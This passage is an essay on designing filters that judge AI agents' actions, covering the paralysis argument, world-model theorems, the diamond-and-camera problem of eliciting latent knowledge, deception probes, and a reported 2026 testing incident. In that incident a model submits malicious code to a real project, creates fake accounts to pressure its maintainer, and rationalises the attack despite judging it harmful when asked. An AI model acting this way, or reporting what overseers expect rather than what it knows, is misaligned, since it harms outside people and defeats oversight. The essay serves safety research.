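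MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary life to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low total saves someone's life, a total at or above the average kills someone, and whoever rolls gets a dollar. Most non-consequentialists would refuse to roll, since the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. Applied to ordinary life, the same reasoning implies that people should sit still. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it to argue that the standard view of harm needs to change.

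Blocking an action is a filter's equivalent of staying at home. A filter would block everything if it looked ahead without limit and gave more weight to harms the agent causes than to harms that follow from a block. LawZero's guardrail avoids this because it compares the risk of harm with and without the action. Untraceable harms don't affect the result if they are equally likely in both cases.

### Cluelessness

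The philosopher James Lenman had used similar facts in 2000 to criticise consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. If most of an action's consequences are unknowable, nobody can tell on this view whether it was right. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the argument with the Holocaust. It changed who was born afterwards, so a consequentialist would have almost no way of knowing whether Hitler acted wrongly, even though he obviously did.

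The usual answer is that people should act on expected consequences. According to *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay on Lenman's argument, unknowable effects are no reason for or against any option, so people should choose by the known effects. Saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, whatever happens centuries later. Lenman rejects this answer, but *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) offers another reason for optimism. People can follow patterns of action that tend to have better results than others, even if nobody can trace the effects of a single action.

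The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. In simple cases, we have no more reason to expect good distant effects from one option than from the other, so these effects cancel out. In complex cases, we have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Deleting old server logs, for example, leaves less for a future intruder to steal but removes records that could reveal an earlier break-in. A filter can't treat these effects as equal just because it is unclear which is larger. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves thinks. In her slides on cluelessness, Greaves adds that the problem affects every plausible moral theory, since they all give consequences some importance.

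### Limits on responsibility

Lenman thinks people should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. This would block the paralysis argument if "foreseeable" could be defined well. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a fixed minimum probability doesn't work as a definition. Suppose the minimum is p, and pressing a button has a chance just below p of killing one person. If the person about to press it learns that it could kill a million people with the same probability, they should clearly reconsider.

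A fixed minimum probability also gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities, an objection that *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) considers. A filter that ignored every harm with a probability below 0.1% would ignore 100 different ways of losing a client's files, each with a probability of 0.04%, although together they amount to a risk of about 4%. The filter has to add up related harms and use a lower minimum for worse ones, but neither requirement sets a date after which harms stop counting.

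Another proposal is to end responsibility where somebody else makes a free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing he will use them against civilians. The sale seems wrong even if a competitor would have supplied the same weapons. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, an online essay, answers that people blame the arms trader but not every supply chain that made some murder possible, so their idea of causing harm must be narrower than making it possible. A filter that ignored everything after another person's choice would let an agent send a customer's bank details to a known fraudster. The horizon has to extend past that choice when the filter has evidence of what the person will do.

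MacAskill and Mogensen argue that an action can count as doing harm even when it works through a very long and complicated chain of causes. They imagine a magician's box with millions of hidden mechanisms. Nobody knows how it works, but pressing a button on top will kill a person in the front row, and whoever presses it has plainly killed that person. The example is an objection to giving a filter any horizon measured in steps. A script may run through millions of operations before it deletes a database, and the filter should still block it if the outcome is predictable.

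Another defence of driving to the supermarket is that it is fair to everyone, because it makes nobody worse off in expectation. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone in a town might be safer on average if the town bought such ambulances, but many people would still object to them. A filter based on this defence would allow harms that could fall on anyone, as long as each person's expected benefit was large enough. The defence gives no reason to shorten the filter's horizon.

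It also doesn't help much that some future victims wouldn't have existed without the action. If harm means being worse off than without the action, many people born because of the action don't count as harmed by it. But those people can injure others who would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that it will take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the action. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) defends a definition that compares how well off people are with how well off they were before. She concludes that the distinction between doing and allowing harm can still guide decisions with long-term effects.

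Staying still can also do harm. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves, staying there seems much closer to killing than to letting die. A filter can cause the same kind of harm by blocking an action halfway through a task. If an agent has locked a database for maintenance and the filter blocks the command that unlocks it, the firm's programs will stop working. Such cases show that blocking is sometimes harmful, but not that it is usually as bad as acting, which is what defeating the paralysis argument would require.

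MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way to avoid paralysis is for people to devote their lives to improving the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Such actions have expected long-term benefits that could outweigh their unforeseeable harms. This would be a far worse rule for a filter than a limited horizon, because the filter would have to block an ordinary disk clean-up unless the clean-up improved humanity's prospects.

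### Whether a limited horizon is principled

Time alone is a poor way to limit which harms a filter considers. A filter that looks only a week ahead will miss the failed invoice run, even if the failure is predictable from the billing program's schedule. The harm is just as bad in the fourth week as in the first. There may still be practical reasons for a horizon of a week or ten steps, such as saving computing time or limiting the build-up of errors.

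A better boundary depends on evidence. A filter can ignore an effect if its evidence gives no reason to expect the effect to be more likely, or worse, when the action is allowed than when it is blocked. This boundary is principled for a filter that compares expected harm with and without the action, because counting such effects would not change its decisions. The boundary moves as the filter gets more evidence. The failed invoice run may be outside the boundary before the filter has the job schedule, but it is inside afterwards.

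The same defence doesn't work for a filter that strictly prohibits causing harm. Such a filter gives more weight to the harms an action causes than to those that follow from blocking it, so the two don't cancel out even when they are equally likely. Its designer has to leave out distant effects because the filter would otherwise block every action, so the horizon is only a practical limit.

Comparing expected harm has its own problem. A filter that compared only expected deaths would allow someone to roll the enchanted dice for a dollar, because the expected number of deaths is about the same whether or not anyone rolls. A designer who wants to forbid the roll has to give extra weight to causing a death, and then needs a separate reason to ignore the deaths that may follow from a trip to the supermarket. One possible reason is that the dice are a known mechanism for killing people, while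 nobody can identify any particular death that the trip makes more likely. That matches how people usually assign blame, but MacAskill and Mogensen would reply that people can be confident the trip will cause deaths even if they can't say whose.

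## Whether the filter must be as capable as the agent, and as trustworthy

Whatever threshold a designer chooses, the filter has to estimate the probability of harm, and people have to be able to trust the estimate. Critics doubt both. They argue that a filter must be about as capable as the agent to judge a capable agent, and that people would then have as much reason to distrust the filter as the agent.

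### Why a competent agent must contain a world model

Two theorems from Google DeepMind are relevant to how much knowledge a filter needs. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that make a single decision in an environment described by a causal model. A causal model describes which variables directly influence which others, and how strongly. It also predicts what happens when somebody intervenes, for example by switching off a billing program, which a table of correlations does not.

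The theorem has three main assumptions. The decision must not affect the environment, just as a diagnosis doesn't change which disease a patient has. The best decision must depend on how the environment works, since otherwise an ignorant agent could do equally well. And the agent must keep choosing well after a wide range of changes to the environment, when told what has changed. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, an observer could use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the decision's value. If the choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

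A filter's verdict can meet these assumptions if its only aim is to be right about the harm. Suppose a filter blocks the deletion of a folder whenever the probability that some program needs it is above 10%. An observer wants to find p, the probability that a program needs the folder when the monthly billing job is switched on. The observer tells the filter that the job is on with probability q, and that otherwise no program needs the folder. The overall probability is then q × p. The observer raises q from zero until the filter changes its verdict from "allow" to "block", which happens when

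q × p = 10%

If the verdict changes at q = 20%, p is 50%. The observer then repeats the procedure with the billing job switched off. If the verdict now changes only at q = 80%, p is 12.5%, so switching the job on makes it more likely that a program needs the folder. The proof uses comparisons like this to recover the whole causal model.

A filter that stays accurate across many changes must therefore encode the causes of harm, which supports the critics' claim that it needs broad knowledge. But the theorem only requires the filter to know what affects its verdict, which doesn't include how to write a good clean-up script.

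The second theorem covers agents whose actions change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, and on each goal its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. Then

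|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an agent must try to restart a faulty server 100 times, and can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. A competent agent pursues whichever is more likely, so as r increases, it switches from aiming for more than r to aiming for at most r. If it switches at about r = 70, an observer can infer that each attempt has roughly a 70% chance of success, without looking inside the agent.

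The formula also allows an agent's estimates for rare events to be far off relative to their probability. With δ at 20% and n at 51, the estimate of a 50% probability can be off by about 11 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 0.2%, the estimate can be off by about one percentage point, or five times the probability itself. Guaranteeing that this error is at most 0.1 percentage points would require an n of about 5,000. An agent can therefore be good at fairly long tasks without being able to tell an acceptable deletion from an unacceptable one at the 0.2% threshold. Richens and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need a world model at all.

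They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. An office server violates other assumptions, because the agent can't observe everything that matters and can't undo some actions, such as permanently deleting the only copy of a folder. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly visible environments, but irreversible losses are among the harms a filter most needs to predict.

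### Judging an action without having to find it

The theorems suggest that anyone who can build a very general agent can also build a predictor with much of the same knowledge. They don't show that a filter needs all of the agent's knowledge, or that the agent has everything the filter needs. For example, an agent can free disk space very well without representing legal holds, because they don't affect how full the disk is. A filter for that agent has to represent legal holds but doesn't need a detailed model of file compression.

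A filter also has less work to do, because it doesn't have to search for a plan. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. If an agent can choose among ten commands at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, while the filter examines only the commands the agent proposes.

Checking that an action is harmless is harder than checking that it works. A filter can check the proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, but it can't tell from a delete command alone whether anyone needs the folder. The agent has to find one way to finish its task, while the filter has to rule out every serious way the action could cause harm. The filter may also have too little computing power. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that some models can act on harmful requests that much weaker filters can't recognise.

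Developers can make the filter's job easier by requiring the agent to submit evidence. For example, the agent could name the backup that contains the folder, and the filter could open that backup and compare the files. This works well for facts that a single record can establish, but less well for showing that something, such as a legal hold, doesn't exist. The agent would have to show that it had looked everywhere a hold might be recorded.

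Checking can become as hard as acting when harm depends on facts that only the agent has gathered. Suppose an agent reads 300 emails to plan a clean-up, and one of them mentions that a client still uses `/srv/projects/2019`. Later, the agent proposes to delete the folder. A filter that receives only the user's request and the command cannot tell that the client still uses it. To catch the error, the filter would have to read the same emails or receive the agent's record of them. Rereading all the emails takes more computation and exposes the filter to any instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. Reading a summary by the agent takes less, but the summary may leave out the email that matters.

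Researchers could measure how capable a filter has to be by adapting the proposed test of foresight, in which filters judge past actions with known consequences. They would build filters from models ranging from much weaker than the agent to somewhat stronger, and plot each filter's false negative rate against its capability. If the rate stopped falling at a capability far below the agent's, that would support the view that checking is easier, but if it kept falling until the filter matched the agent, that would support the critics.

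In one round of the test, the researchers should give every filter the agent's full record, so that a lack of information doesn't look like a lack of capability. They should also repeat the test with an agent rewarded for getting blocked plans through in another form, because such an agent will look for whatever the weaker filters miss.

### The diamond and the camera

A filter may have all the necessary knowledge and still give reports that don't match it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that contains a diamond, and a camera films the diamond. Developers have trained a predictor to forecast the camera's footage for any sequence of actions. People look at the forecast and approve the sequence if it shows the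 diamond still there at the end.

Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, so the footage still shows a diamond. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, because an accurate forecast depends on what is really in front of the camera. But this information is spread over many internal values that nobody can read directly. The developers therefore train another component, a reporter, on cases that people have labelled, so that it can use those values to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

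Two very different reporters could result. An honest reporter translates what the predictor represents, while an imitator works out what a person watching the footage would believe:

| What happens | Label people give | Honest reporter | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
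| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | In the vault | Stolen | In the vault |

If the training cases all resemble the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If the training data also include a case like the last row, labeled as people would label it, the honest reporter loses points for answering correctly. Collecting more labels of this kind therefore makes the problem worse.

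Developers of learned filters face the same difficulty. Suppose reviewers label deleting a folder as harmless because they don't know that the folder synchronises with a client's computer. A filter trained on such labels could represent the client's loss internally and still report a risk of 0.1%, because a reviewer would have given that estimate. The filter doesn't need a goal of its own to do this, so removing a predictor's goals is not enough to make it honest. LawZero's design for Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem by separating claims from facts in the training data.

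### Attempts to get an honest answer

Giving the people who label the cases more time, better instruments and help from other AI systems means they are fooled less often, but they will still be fooled in some cases if the predictor has information that no one can check. Another idea is to penalise reporters for being complicated or slow, because an imitator has to model a person's beliefs as well as the vault. However, if the predictor represents the vault in terms very different from human concepts, translating them could be more complicated than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, but they found a possible counterexample to each one they considered.

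Later researchers have mostly asked what works on existing models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked inside a model for a signal that behaves like truth. They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal values, to minimise

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ is the probability that the probe gives to a statement and p₂ the probability it gives to the statement's negation. The first term penalises the probe if the two don't add up to 100%, and the second if it fails to take a side. The method needs no human labels, so human errors can't mislead it. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other signals pass the same test, including the opinion of a character in the text. A person's beliefs about the diamond can be just as consistent as the truth, so the probe might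 find the imitator's answer.

Probes trained on known truths have done better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost in those cases, measured by how well it separated true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging for filters, which have to learn from cases people can check and then judge cases people can't. But the researchers knew the answers to the harder questions too, and the models had learned a simple rule about when to be wrong.

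In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* that a probe on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag only 1% of ordinary chats. They still judged such probes too weak to be a robust defence. A probe for lying may also miss an imitator, which has learned to report what people believe and might not represent its answer as a lie.

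Richens and colleagues suggest another route. Their method recovers a world model from an agent's choices, and developers could use that model to check the agent's plans without asking the agent anything. But the observer has to specify the states, and if the states are camera images, the recovered model predicts only camera images. To recover probabilities about the diamond itself, the observer needs an agent that reliably achieves goals concerning the real diamond. Checking that the agent achieves them requires some other way to tell where the diamond is.

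None of these methods is a general solution. In October 2026, investigators of a serious incident still had to rely on models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and acknowledged that it was unclear how to verify either.

### What models answer when somebody else asks

The incident happened in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's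 maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. To test whether this belief explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access. They started from the model's own summary of its earlier work, at the point where it was about to submit the code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs the model resumed its task. In others the researchers asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person or fall outside the permitted scope.

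Given about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (95% Wilson interval 4% to 30%). Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

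This is good evidence for separating judgement from action. Given the same information, the same model often made a better decision when asked to judge than when acting as the agent. A filter no more capable than the agent could have stopped many of these attacks by asking the question before each step and enforcing the answer. Part of the benefit may come just from asking. Of the runs in which models continued the attack, between 11% and 57%, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

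Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. A filter has no task to finish, so it has less reason to accept such arguments.

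The agent's own caution was a poor substitute for a filter. In another 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. When it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an email account, rather than the potential harm.

### Why the separate judgement may not hold

The separate judgement was weakest under the conditions closest to the real incident. With fewer than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 gave the correct answer less than half the time. A filter built from the same model and given only the agent's original summary would therefore probably have allowed the attack. Most of the other models answered correctly far more consistently, which suggests using a different model for the filter. However, all the models tested gave some invalid arguments when asked whether the maintainer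 was real.

The answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Telling the models to investigate the maintainer before answering didn't necessarily help, since Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, though the other models did in most runs.

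Mythos 5's judgement also deteriorated during the attack. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked it the question after every turn, and it answered that the maintainer was simulated more often as the attack continued. New information didn't justify this change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had found and judged that it counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour of a connection in only one.

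The agent's full record contains facts that the filter may need, but it also contains the reasoning that led the agent to act wrongly. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Auto mode reduces this danger by withholding such reasoning from its classifier, but the classifier then also lacks some useful facts. A filter that looks up the facts itself can avoid both problems, but it has to repeat some of the agent's work.

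The harm was also easy to recognise once the facts were clear. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and few people would disagree that planting malicious code in a stranger's project is harmful. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an honest reporter from an imitator, because the true answer was also the one a well-informed person would expect. Those two answers differ in the case of the diamond and the picture. The test also didn't include an agent trying to make a harmful action look harmless to a separate filter.

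### Testing a filter where its supervisors are wrong

To test the filter's honesty, researchers need cases where they know the truth but the people who label its training data don't. In the vault, they could install a second camera and keep its footage from the labellers. On an office server, they could show the labellers only the request, the command and the server's logs, while recording what happens on clients' computers.

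The filter's predictor would learn to forecast many later events, including complaints from clients, while the reporter would learn only from the reviewers' labels. The researchers would then select deletions that the reviewers had labeled harmless but that had destroyed a client's files. For some of these, the predictor would correctly forecast a complaint about missing files, which is evidence that it represents the loss. If the reporter still rates those deletions harmless, it is imitating the reviewers. If it reports the loss, imitation can't explain the result.

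The researchers should run the test with several models, with and without access to the agent's reasoning, and with an agent that has practised getting actions past the filter. They should also reserve some kinds of hidden harm for the test and not use them during development. Otherwise, developers might adjust the reporter until it recognised synchronised folders, without learning whether it would report a harm they had not thought to record.
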